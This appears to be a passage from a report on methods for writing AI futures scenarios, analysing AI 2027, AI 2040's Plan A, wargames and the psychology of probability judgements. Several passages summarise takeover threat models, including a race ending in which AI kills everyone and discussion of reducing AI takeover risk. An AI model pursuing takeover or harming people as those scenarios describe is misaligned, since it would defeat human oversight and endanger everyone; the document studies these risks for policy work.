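The participants wrote 22 stories. In one, a tech millionaire moves his research team to a small, energy-rich country to build an AI that will end climate change, and doesn't realise that his hosts are turning it into a weapons factory. In another, a Nigerian mother loses her baby after treatments from "AI doctors" fail, and discovers that other babies are dying the same way because the system is much less reliable than everyone believes. A flag for that story might be a country whose clinics stop sending blood samples to laboratories because the AI's diagnosis is cheaper. (That flag is an invented one.)

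A story like this can reveal details that a fault tree leaves out. A tree might include the condition "medical AI gives wrong diagnoses" and its probability. The story prompts participants to ask who would notice the errors, whom they would tell, and why nobody would listen. Those questions lead to practical remedies, such as an independent register of infant deaths.

But the 22 stories don't show how likely any threat is, and their content depends on who took part. The participants named in the report come mainly from American universities, the military and the Secret Service, so it isn't surprising that the three main threats in the lab's analysis were surveillance and coercion, AI weapons factories, and the careless destabilisation of national security. The story about the dead babies in Nigeria doesn't fit any of these well.

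With 2027 only weeks away, some of this has proved accurate. Johnson and colleagues warned that AI weapons are much harder to track than munitions factories, which inspectors can find because materials arrive at a physical site. RAND found that by 2026, AI agents had made cyberattacks possible for novices, who don't need a factory.

### A backcast from a goal

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, starts from an outcome its writers want. It describes "Plan A", in which the world reaches superintelligence safely. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

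In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. In a launch post also titled *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say that without the two governments' action it would have arrived in 2030. Under the deal, companies publish all their AI research, and dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders. Each side can also destroy the other's AI data centres if it catches the other cheating, an arrangement the group calls mutually assured compute destruction. ("Compute" is the computing power that AI needs.)

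This is backcasting in Robinson's original sense. But the group describes the adoption of Plan A as a recommendation and its effects as predictions. From 2029 on, the story is therefore a forward trace whose predictions are conditional on the deal happening, which the group doesn't expect. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the group puts the chance of Plan A happening at 3 to 15 percent, and the chance that the deal collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent. If the second figure assumes that the deal exists, the chance that a deal is signed and holds up for ten years is about 2 to 8 percent. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has since changed his estimate of the chance of adoption.

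A plan can be good even if it is unlikely to be adopted. Plans for disarmament or ending a war often start out unlikely, and people can make them more likely by arguing for them. But after reading 11 years of detailed, mostly successful history, a reader may forget how much of it depends on what happens in 2029.

### When advocates test their own plan

The group wrote Plan A as a story partly to test it. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that anyone with a proposal try to write a plausible scenario in which it improves the world, asking at every step what happens next. The writer also has to ask whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone in the story has already done what best serves their interests, given what the others are doing.

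The group gives examples of proposals that run into trouble this way. Retraining programmes helped in earlier waves of automation, but if AI can do all office work, the scenario writer has to say which jobs people retrain for and how long before AI can do those too. Someone who wants America to beat China to AGI has to decide what America does with its lead in the year before China catches up. A law that makes developers liable for harm might prevent some reckless product launches, but it may do little once a company has to choose between using an AI it doesn't trust and losing a race to a rival two months behind.

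*Scenario scrutiny* is a minimum standard. The group compares it to asking a construction firm for blueprints, which help weed out unrealistic bids but don't prove that the firm deserves the contract.

Writing the scenario exposed at least one gap in the group's plan. In an early version, the United States and China agreed to a pause, but the group then noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet, so they added a crash programme to develop it. A backcast should work this way, with a missing condition for one step becoming an earlier step. The group had every reason to find this gap, because the story didn't make sense without the programme and the programme was easy to add.

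*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research organisation Forethought, provides a harder test because it describes a problem that threatens the whole design. Plan A pauses progress in AI software from about 2030 but lets the stock of computing power keep growing, by about 100 times by 2033 and another 100 times by 2040. If the deal broke down, that extra computing power would speed up the runaway burst of AI self-improvement that the plan was meant to prevent. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase would make the burst about five times as fast. A burst that would have taken a year without the plan would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

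Forethought's writer had raised this problem in comments on a draft, and the group relies on the threat to destroy data centres to deal with it. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated in 2040 and China responded as agreed, both countries would lose their data centres and most of their factories and robots, leaving them with the computing power they had kept in storage. China's computing power would fall from about a half of America's to a tenth. China might well prefer to race, and an American president who expected that would have less reason not to cheat.

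That is a question about incentives, and scenario scrutiny involves asking such questions. Advocates can ask it of themselves, but they also decide how the characters answer. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who worked on drafts, explains that America makes only good choices in the story while everyone else behaves naturally. This is reasonable in a recommendation to the American government, but as a test it leaves out the cases in which America cheats, elects a president who dislikes the deal, or hesitates for a few days when it should act.

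The scenario also can't test its own assumptions. Friedman argues that a stress test can't just assume the political change the plan depends on. He thinks access to algorithms and time to catch up would attract China, but that Washington is most likely to reject those concessions. He also thinks Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Other critics reject an earlier premise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom thezvi quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doesn't believe that superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent, and adding more detail about 2035 can't settle whether he is right.

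Forethought's criticism itself depends on how likely the AI race is to end in extinction anyway, an estimate that comes from outside the scenario. If the risk is already 99 percent, a faster burst of self-improvement can hardly make things worse. If it is 10 percent, the stored computing power could make it much higher. So people who accept Soares's 69 percent and people who accept Carlsmith's original 5 percent could agree on every event in the scenario and still disagree about whether to sign the deal.

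A backcast from a goal also tends to leave out downsides that don't block the goal. Forethought worries that Plan A would bring China close to America in computing power and algorithms. It thinks this would make China more likely to win a race if the deal failed, which could lead to a single global dictator. It still thinks the plan would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase this risk, and it is sympathetic to Plan A overall. It suggests starting instead with a pause on new computing power and letting software improve slowly. Governments could later switch to Plan A by building data centres, whereas switching from Plan A to a pause would mean destroying them.

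Outsiders could find these weaknesses only because the group's plan is so specific. Forethought calculated the speed-up from yearly growth figures that the group had published, which nobody could do with a call for "responsible international cooperation". The group also warns that writing a scenario can make its writers too confident in it. Its detailed story may therefore be more useful for helping critics find flaws in the plan than for helping advocates test it.

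A better test would let someone else write what happens after 2029. The AI Futures Project already runs tabletop exercises in which each player follows the interests of one government or company, and it values them because the resulting stories are roughly in equilibrium. Someone playing China's leader could decide whether to destroy the data centres without needing the plan to succeed. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) also wants to see competing scenarios for other plans, since nobody has publicly worked those out in nearly as much depth. As *AI 2040* points out, though, testing a rival's policy this way is a lot of work for little rhetorical gain, so someone would probably have to pay for it.

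## Writing a future one step at a time

The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A to arrive at an ending it wanted. It had written its earlier scenario, published in April 2025, forward from the present. The writers asked what would probably happen next, wrote that down, and asked again.

This method lies between forward tracing and end-state scenarios. Each step follows from the earlier ones, as in a forward trace, but the writers don't start from a single assumed event or hold the background fixed. They have to work out how companies, governments and the public all change at each step, so they end up with a complete future world and a history of how it came about.

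### From 2025 to two endings

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to do a growing share of its research. In early 2026, the AI speeds up its work on better algorithms by 50 percent. By March 2027, the company has a *superhuman coder*, which can do any coding task its best engineer can do, faster and more cheaply. China steals the model, the American and Chinese governments intervene, and by the end of the year AI surpasses people at every task.

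The team wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then the next period, and so on until it reached an ending. It then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. In the first one they reached, the race with China continues and AI kills everyone. They then wrote a more hopeful ending from roughly the same premises, which took several attempts. The endings diverge when a committee of officials and company leaders decides whether to race on or slow down. Because they wanted the second ending to be hopeful, it is partly a backcast.

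For 2025 and 2026, the team mostly extended straight lines on graphs of computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI in the story speeds up AI research, and the lines bend upward. The writers warn that they are much less certain from this point, and that progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. But the prose stays just as specific. In January 2027, for instance, OpenBrain's latest model is as good at choosing research questions as a 25th-percentile scientist at the company.

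### Ten likely steps

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has a probability of 0.8 if all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole scenario is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

The whole story is therefore very unlikely, even though each step is likely. People easily miss this, partly because of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than one of its own parts.

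The story may still be the most likely single path. If each step has only one alternative, with a probability of 0.2, each path with one surprise has a probability of about 0.03. But there are ten such paths, and 45 more with two surprises. On average, two of the ten steps will turn out differently, so a future without surprises would be unusual.

The same problem affects the story's content. Any particular scientific breakthrough is unlikely in any particular month, so a writer who always chose the most likely option might describe years of research without any discoveries. The *AI 2027* team didn't follow this rule strictly, and also aimed for a course of events that seemed plausible as a whole. That was sensible, but it makes the story harder to interpret, because it is neither strictly the most likely path nor a typical one picked at random.

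Choosing the most likely step each time can also miss the most likely path. Suppose the office AI has a 55 percent chance of arriving suddenly and a 45 percent chance of arriving gradually. After a sudden arrival, the government might raise benefits (40 percent), ban the system (30 percent) or do nothing (30 percent). After a gradual arrival, there is a 90 percent chance that it extends its existing programmes. A writer who goes step by step will choose the sudden arrival and then higher benefits, a path with a probability of 22 percent. By choosing the sudden arrival at the first step, the writer rules out the gradual arrival followed by extended programmes, which has a probability of about 41 percent.

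### The most likely year and the middle year

The title *AI 2027* caused a misunderstanding that depends on the difference between a forecast's *mode*, which is its single most likely value, and its *median*, which has half the probability on either side.

Here is an invented forecast of when AI takes over AI research.

| 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 20% | 12% | 8% | 25% |

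The mode, or most likely year, is 2027, but there is only a 35 percent chance that the event has happened by the end of that year. The median is 2028, when the cumulative probability passes 50 percent. Forecasts of this kind tend to skew towards later dates because the event can't happen before today but could be delayed for decades.

Similarly, the AI 2027 team's most likely year at publication was 2027, but its medians were somewhat later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, explains that project director Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the work. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians as late as the early 2030s. Alexander suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about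 a one in five chance that events move at least that fast. One of the writers gave the same figure for himself in a comment on the blog post *My AI predictions for 2027*.

At first, the front page mentioned the later medians only in a footnote. In November 2025 the team added a more prominent note to prevent misunderstandings.

Writers can also set a date too early by adding up the most likely length of each step. If each of four consecutive steps has a 60 percent chance of taking 3 months and a 40 percent chance of taking 12, the most likely lengths add up to one year. But the chance that all four take 3 months is only 13 percent, and the average total is more than two years.

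### How the predictions held up

Kokotajlo had already written a scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. He predicted that AI models would write out their reasoning before answering, that developers would spend more computing power on each answer, that training runs would cost $100 million, and that the United States would impose sweeping controls on chip exports.

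Astral Codex Ten lists three misses. Kokotajlo expected the chip controls in mid-2024 and expected AI to beat people at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The rise in AI-generated propaganda he expected didn't happen. Alexander is a colleague of Kokotajlo's, but the reviewer in Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, who rejects much of the newer scenario, agrees with him and calls the 2021 one "shockingly accurate". But one good result is limited evidence for the method, since people remember Kokotajlo's scenario largely because it did well, and there is no list of forgotten scenarios to compare it with.

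*AI 2027* has a more systematic record because its writers graded it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario and estimated that overall progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software problems, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the prediction. The race between American companies was much closer than predicted, with a lead of zero to two months instead of three to nine.

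The overall figure depends on the averaging method. The AI Futures Project averaged over categories so that the 7 of its 15 predictions about computing power wouldn't dominate. A simple average of the 15 gives 75 percent. By August 2026, with more data, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated the pace at 70 to 90 percent.

Three months later, the scenario looked too slow on the measure most important to its plot, which is how much AI speeds up AI progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, they had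 put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 percent, even in their most aggressive model.

All of them now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI down. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

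During 2025, the writers repeatedly pushed back their forecasts for major milestones. Then AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an *automated coder*, an AI so useful for coding that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. In August he moved it again, to November 2027. The original story may prove more accurate than the forecasts its writers made after publishing it.

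Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims that AGI is near, had taken the longer forecasts as a concession. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was". That much certainty now looks misplaced. But the dramatic events that made the scenario famous are still set in the future, so nobody can yet judge how accurate they are.

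### Better at machines than at people

Most other forecasters were further off, and they expected too little progress rather than too much. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with what different groups had expected. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it.

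Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. He also gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by the end of 2027. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. In late 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers had given a median estimate of about 2054 for such a solution.

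Part of Todd's explanation is that AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. *AI 2027* projected that the new trend would continue and then speed up, and Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts. He relies partly on the *AI 2027* team's own grading, but also on revenue, which anyone can check.

The two scenarios were less reliable about how governments and the public would respond.

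| Prediction | Subject | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | Capability | 74.5 percent |
| AI starts to automate coding in early 2026 | Capability | It did |
| Leading company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | Customers | About $65 billion |
| United States restricts chip exports in mid-2024 | Government | Late 2022 |
| China merges its AI projects from mid-2026 | Government | Not by August 2026 |
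| AI-generated propaganda rises | Public | It didn't |
| The public pays more attention to AI | Public | No change in the chosen survey |

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes the scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", as "very on-point". The section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. The team's biggest error was about public attention, though they suspect they chose a poor survey, since AI does seem to be on more people's minds than a year ago.

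Errors about capability are mostly about speed, so a planner can easily correct them by keeping the story and changing the dates. But it makes little sense to say that China is merging its companies at 75 percent of the predicted pace, because its leaders either decide to merge them or don't. If they don't, the planner has to rewrite everything later in the story that depends on the merger. The errors about society also go in both directions, with chip controls arriving early and propaganda not arriving at all, so a planner can't apply a standard correction. Seven predictions are too few to be conclusive, but people's choices are harder to extrapolate than test scores.

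Knowing the capabilities in advance might not have helped much in forecasting the economy. Todd and most other forecasters badly underestimated the technology, but they correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by late 2026. Someone who had known the 2026 test scores in early 2025 might well have predicted mass layoffs.

### When opponents choose the next step

In the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising*, four teams compete to develop advanced AI, two as governments and two as technology companies. Every turn, each team commits to its actions without knowing what the others are doing, and a facilitator works out the combined result, so no single writer decides what happens next. A team can take only two policy actions per turn, so it always has to leave something undone. It also spends research effort on possible AI discoveries from a chart that the designers drew up in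 advance. The facilitator tracks each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber strength.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. A specialist in eliciting expert knowledge asked the three senior facilitators a structured set of questions about what policymakers need to know, which storylines and strategies kept recurring, and how running the games had changed their own views.

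The facilitators remembered that races between teams made the world less stable. Teams often reached international agreements but had trouble maintaining them. Cybersecurity was critical to AI development, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of the game.

These are recollections, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. Some of the findings also follow from the game's design. It puts teams in something like a race and is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it is unsurprising that players learn races are dangerous. The trouble with agreements is more informative, because players made and broke the agreements themselves.

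That is also where a single author is weakest. Suppose an author thinks each of four powers is 70 percent likely to show restraint. Restraint is the most likely choice for each, so in the story all four show it. If they decide independently, the chance of that is only 24 percent. In a game, one impatient team can ruin the plan, and the author can't change that team's decision.

Opponents also act before they see each other's moves. An author might write that the government taxes the office AI to pay for benefits, and then ask how the company responds. A team playing the company might guess that the tax is coming and move the business abroad in the same turn, while another government offers it cheap electricity. An author who has just introduced the tax as the solution is less likely to think of this.

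The tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027* work in a similar way. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the group has run its exercise more than 30 times, with 8 to 14 people playing for four hours. The exercise starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The group calls this the last point in the scenario that feels close to a robust prediction. After that, the games diverge. Sometimes the governments are "asleep at the wheel", sometimes China invades Taiwan, and a few games end in a world war. The published scenario includes two endings from a much wider range.

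Players are also limited by their own assumptions. Past participants include AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists. A congressional staffer who plays China's leader can surprise the author, but may still do what people in Washington expect of China.

### Criticisms and replies

Inference Magazine's reviewer agrees that AI will progress very fast, but thinks the scenario reads like a "backwards rationalisation" of how runaway AI progress could happen. That would mean the writers chose steps that led where they already expected to go, instead of asking what would come next. The writers deny having aimed for any ending. Both claims could be true, because people who expect an explosion in AI progress will tend to find the steps towards it likely without aiming for it.

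The review also argues that progress in the story is too smooth. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder, and research goes five times as fast. The reviewer argues that AI companies are short of computing power for experiments, so the extra coders would mostly compete for the same machines. He expects a superhuman coder to speed up research by a factor of 1.2 to 3. The speedup of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's report is within that range, but Anthropic reached it before anyone had built a superhuman coder, so the lower end now looks much too low. It is still unclear whether the factor of five is right.

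The reviewer's doubts about revenue now look less justified. He thought it unreasonable to expect one company to have about $100 billion in revenue in 2027, since OpenAI itself did not expect $125 billion until 2029. But Anthropic's annualized revenue had already reached about $65 billion by September 2026.

Alexander reports that when an interviewer repeatedly asked Kokotajlo about bottlenecks, he kept answering that his model already included them and would have predicted even faster progress without them. That answer depends on the model being accurate. The group's later model was badly wrong about November 2026, but it predicted slower progress than occurred, so the error doesn't support critics who think the group underestimates bottlenecks.

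In the ending where the race continues, the American committee is "jubilant" at the prospect of a decisive victory over China. The reviewer finds this extremely unrealistic, because great powers fear anything that could undermine nuclear deterrence, and both sides would want ways to check the other's capabilities. The group expects governments to consider extreme moves after April 2027 and thinks major intervention before then is unlikely. But it had to pick one course of action for each government in each ending, and it has predicted this kind of choice wrongly before.

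Marcus objects that such stories distract people from the flaws in AI companies' claims and so give more political power to the companies racing hardest towards AGI. The writers want the reverse, and in their November update they call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. But readers can still take a story about a close race with China as an argument for developing AI faster.

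In every scenario of this kind, one vivid path crowds out the others. The writers reply that they said openly that they were depicting one of many possible futures, and that they offered $2,500 for any high-quality alternative. They also argue that concrete predictions let people find out years later who was right. That is true, but a reader who remembers only the date of the superhuman coder gets no sense of the uncertainty behind it. The reviewer found that Lifland's 80 percent range for one of the remaining obstacles, making the system cheap and fast enough, ran from one month to four years.

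Writers could keep the story and print an uncertainty range beside each important date. In August 2026, for example, Lifland's 80 percent range for the arrival of an automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

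## What imagining a future does to judgements of probability

Printing a range beside each date helps only if the people who supply the range can still judge it well after weeks of working on one story. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how imagining an event changes how likely people think it is. They mostly tested students, with questions about elections, floods, football teams and cars that won't start, and seldom about AI. They also tested one ingredient at a time, such as a missing cause or an assumed failure, and did not compare forward tracing, end-state scenarios and backcasting with one another. Their results may therefore not apply to an AI exercise.

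### The invasion of Poland

In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul estimated the chances of various events in 1983. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely. They asked another group how likely it was that Russia would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and the suspension together. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.)

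The forecasters rated the longer description more than three times as probable as the shorter one, although it can't be more probable, so professionals commit the conjunction fallacy too. They made a smaller error about oil, giving a 30 percent drop in American consumption a chance of 0.22 percent and the same drop together with a dramatic rise in prices 0.36 percent. Tversky and Kahneman suspect the gap was smaller because anyone who imagines such a drop already thinks of high prices.

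Students also judged the more detailed event to be more likely. Among 245 undergraduates, those who read about a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people put its chance at 2.2 percent, while those who read about an earthquake in California causing such a flood said 3.1 percent.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. This makes the result more relevant to scenarios, because a minister who reads a detailed scenario doesn't get the bare outcome to compare it with. A common objection to experiments on the conjunction fallacy is that people who see both "A" and "A and B" take "A" to mean "A without B". This design weakens that objection, because the forecasters who saw only the suspension had no invasion to exclude.

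A detail seems to be most persuasive when it explains the outcome. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Fifty-eight percent wrongly chose the second answer. They gave 90 other students a version in which the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr G. The logic was the same, but age no longer helped to explain the heart attack, and the error rate fell to 29 percent.

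In another experiment, students read about a shady importer under police investigation and ranked the police's possible conclusions by likelihood. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23 percent ranked it above his being a drug addict. This rose to 50 percent when the option included a motive, that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. Motives raised the ranking most when they were reasonable but unlikely to occur to people unprompted, and a good scenario writer supplies motives much like these.

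These results apply most directly to end-state scenarios and to futures written one step at a time. For example, the arms race in GO-Science's Take-Off makes the neglect of safety easier to believe, but it also rules out futures where people neglect safety for other reasons. A long story can therefore become more persuasive while its probability falls towards the 11 percent of the ten-step example.

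Forward tracing has a related problem. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people find it more natural to judge the probability of an effect given its cause than the probability of both together. They propose that people overestimate the joint probability because the higher, conditional figure acts as an *anchor*, a number that pulls later estimates towards it, and not because they deliberately answer the wrong question. In the event tree example, participants spend the day on the 15 percent chance that income support fails given a launch. If someone then asks them for the chance of a launch followed by a failure, the 15 percent is likely to pull their answer above the correct 4.5 percent, even if they understand the difference.

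Asking for counts instead of percentages reduces the error. When students estimated percentages, 65 percent of them gave a higher figure for men who had had a heart attack and were over 55 than for all men who had had a heart attack. When students estimated how many of 100 men were in each group, only about 25 percent made this error. That is a reason to ask officials in how many of 100 possible futures an event would happen, though possible futures are harder to count than heart attacks.

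Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but could be "highly misleading" as the main way to estimate probabilities. They also warned that scenarios make an outcome reached by a sequence of likely steps, such as a plan's success, seem more likely than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. This bias applies to a backcast from a goal. The agreement in *AI 2040* could break down in dozens of ways, each of which looks improbable beside the one detailed history in which it holds.

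### Living with an assumed event

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory then rated him more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Another 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, but their predictions of its record showed no such effect.

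In both experiments, Carroll also asked some students to explain the imagined event. This made no difference, although earlier research had suggested that it would. In a 1977 study, for instance, people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why the patient might later have committed suicide. They knew the suicide was hypothetical, but came to consider it more likely. Carroll's results suggest that picturing an event may be enough to make it seem more probable, because the event then comes to mind more easily.

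Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments of this kind and offered a different account. People who explain or imagine a possibility temporarily assume that it is true and check how well it fits what they know. They then express more confidence in it than they otherwise would. If Koehler is right, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true will have this effect.

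A forward trace is such a task. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency don't estimate the chance of an AI uprising, but they spend two hours acting as though one had occurred, and they may well leave thinking it more likely. The exercise gives them no evidence for this. Suppose an official enters a trace of the office AI believing that a launch has a 20 percent chance, and leaves believing 30. If she also learns, correctly, that heavy job losses would follow half of all launches, her estimate for a launch with job losses rises from 10 to 15 percent. She has reasoned well about the effects and still ended up with a figure that is half as high again as it should be. Like the forecasters in Istanbul, she has overestimated a risk, though she isn't overconfident in the strict sense. (The ten-point rise is invented. Students imagining Jimmy Carter for a few minutes can't tell us how much two hours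 of role play would add, and experienced officials may be harder to sway.)

A second explanation can undo part of the effect. Litchfield and Fan (2007), in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, describe an experiment by Anderson in which people saw data on firefighters' appetite for risk and their job performance. Some explained why risk-takers would make better firefighters, and others explained why they would make worse ones. After learning that the data were fictitious, people who had written one explanation still believed in a stronger relationship than people who had written none. Writing a second explanation, for the opposite relationship, reduced this belief significantly, but people still favoured the relationship they had explained first.

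Organisers who trace only one event give participants no such counterweight. Adding a trace from a world in which the launch fails might provide one, but if Anderson's result carries over, the order of the two traces would still matter.

### The branches nobody drew

The best-known experiment on missing causes used a fault tree for a car that won't start, with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people to divide 100 failures to start among these branches. Others received a tree with three branches removed, so they should have assigned the failures from those branches to "all other problems".

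People who saw a shortened tree moved few of the failures from the missing branches to "all other problems". In one version, which left out the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, they assigned that category 14 of the 100 failures, when it should have received about 47, judging by the answers of people who saw the full tree. Even experienced mechanics added only about half of what they should have.

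*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later comparison of experts and laypeople, also found that those who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased. But even they didn't adjust completely.

This matters for backcasting, and especially for fault trees. In the office example, mass destitution had three routes: a sudden launch, slow erosion and a financial crisis. If no two routes coincide, they account for about 33, 44 and 22 of every 100 futures with that outcome. If the analysts forget slow erosion but include a branch for other causes, that branch should receive 44. If people moved only about 30 percent of the missing share to it, as the students did, it would receive 13, and the sudden launch would rise from 33 to 52. Officials would then attribute more than half of the danger to a single event because the analysts had omitted a gradual cause.

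Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people neglect causes that a fault tree doesn't show. People may not think of the missing causes (availability). They may be unsure what each branch includes, and put an ignition fault under "other engine problems" (ambiguity). Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree would have included anything important (credibility). The remedy depends on which of these applies. Outside reviewers can supply forgotten causes, and clearer labels can reduce ambiguity, but neither would do much about misplaced trust in an official-looking diagram.

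### More parts, more probability

Fischhoff and colleagues asked people to divide failures that had already happened among possible causes. A government usually also wants to know how likely a failure is, and listing more causes raises people's estimates of that likelihood.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain this by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain *support*, the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of description A as against its alternative B is A's share of the total:

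$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

Splitting a description into parts, or *unpacking* it, usually increases its support because each part reminds people of possibilities. In one test, students put the chance that a death had natural causes at 58 percent. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73 percent. Both figures cover the same category, so they should have been equal.

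To rule out the possibility that people had taken the mention of cancer as a hint from the researchers, Tversky and Koehler asked people to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children equalled the last digit of their own telephone number. Nobody could regard that digit as a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 percent.

In the office example, suppose "income support fails by 2035" has a support of 2 and "income support holds" has a support of 8. Under the theory, people then judge failure 20 percent likely. The analysts now replace the first description with "income support fails after an AI launch, after years of slow decline, after a financial crisis, or for some other reason". Its support rises to 3.5, and the judged probability rises to 3.5 out of 11.5, or about 30 percent. Suppose they also list ways income support could hold,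 such as emergency funding, a new tax or slow adoption. If this raises the support for that side to 12, the estimate falls to about 23 percent.

This effect can also occur in people with relevant experience. In one experiment, 32 men who had planned searches for missing people estimated the probability that a lost person in a fictional case was outside the search area. Those who first went through five ways he could have left it gave higher estimates.

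A backcast can therefore distort estimates of the same risk in both directions. Participants overestimate the outcome's probability because they have listed so many causes of it, and they underestimate the contribution of any causes they forgot. These errors may partly cancel out in the total, but participants will still be wrong about where the risk comes from. Soares's suggested remedy for multi-stage arguments, breaking down the good outcome as well, also makes sense here because participants would then consider both outcomes in detail.

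The same effect can occur with end-state scenarios. For example, a report might unpack AI disaster into four kinds but present the good outcome as a single world called "things go well".

### Pronouncing the patient dead

Klein published the premortem method, named after the medical post-mortem, in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and each person privately writes down every reason they can think of, especially reasons that would normally seem impolite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, and the project manager uses the list to improve the plan. The premortem is a short backcast from failure, and psychologists have tested it more directly than any other part of backcasting.

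Klein, citing 1989 research by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying reasons for it. Collins corrects this claim in *The premortem*. People in the research produced about 30 percent more reasons when they treated the outcome as certain, but nobody assessed whether the reasons were any good.

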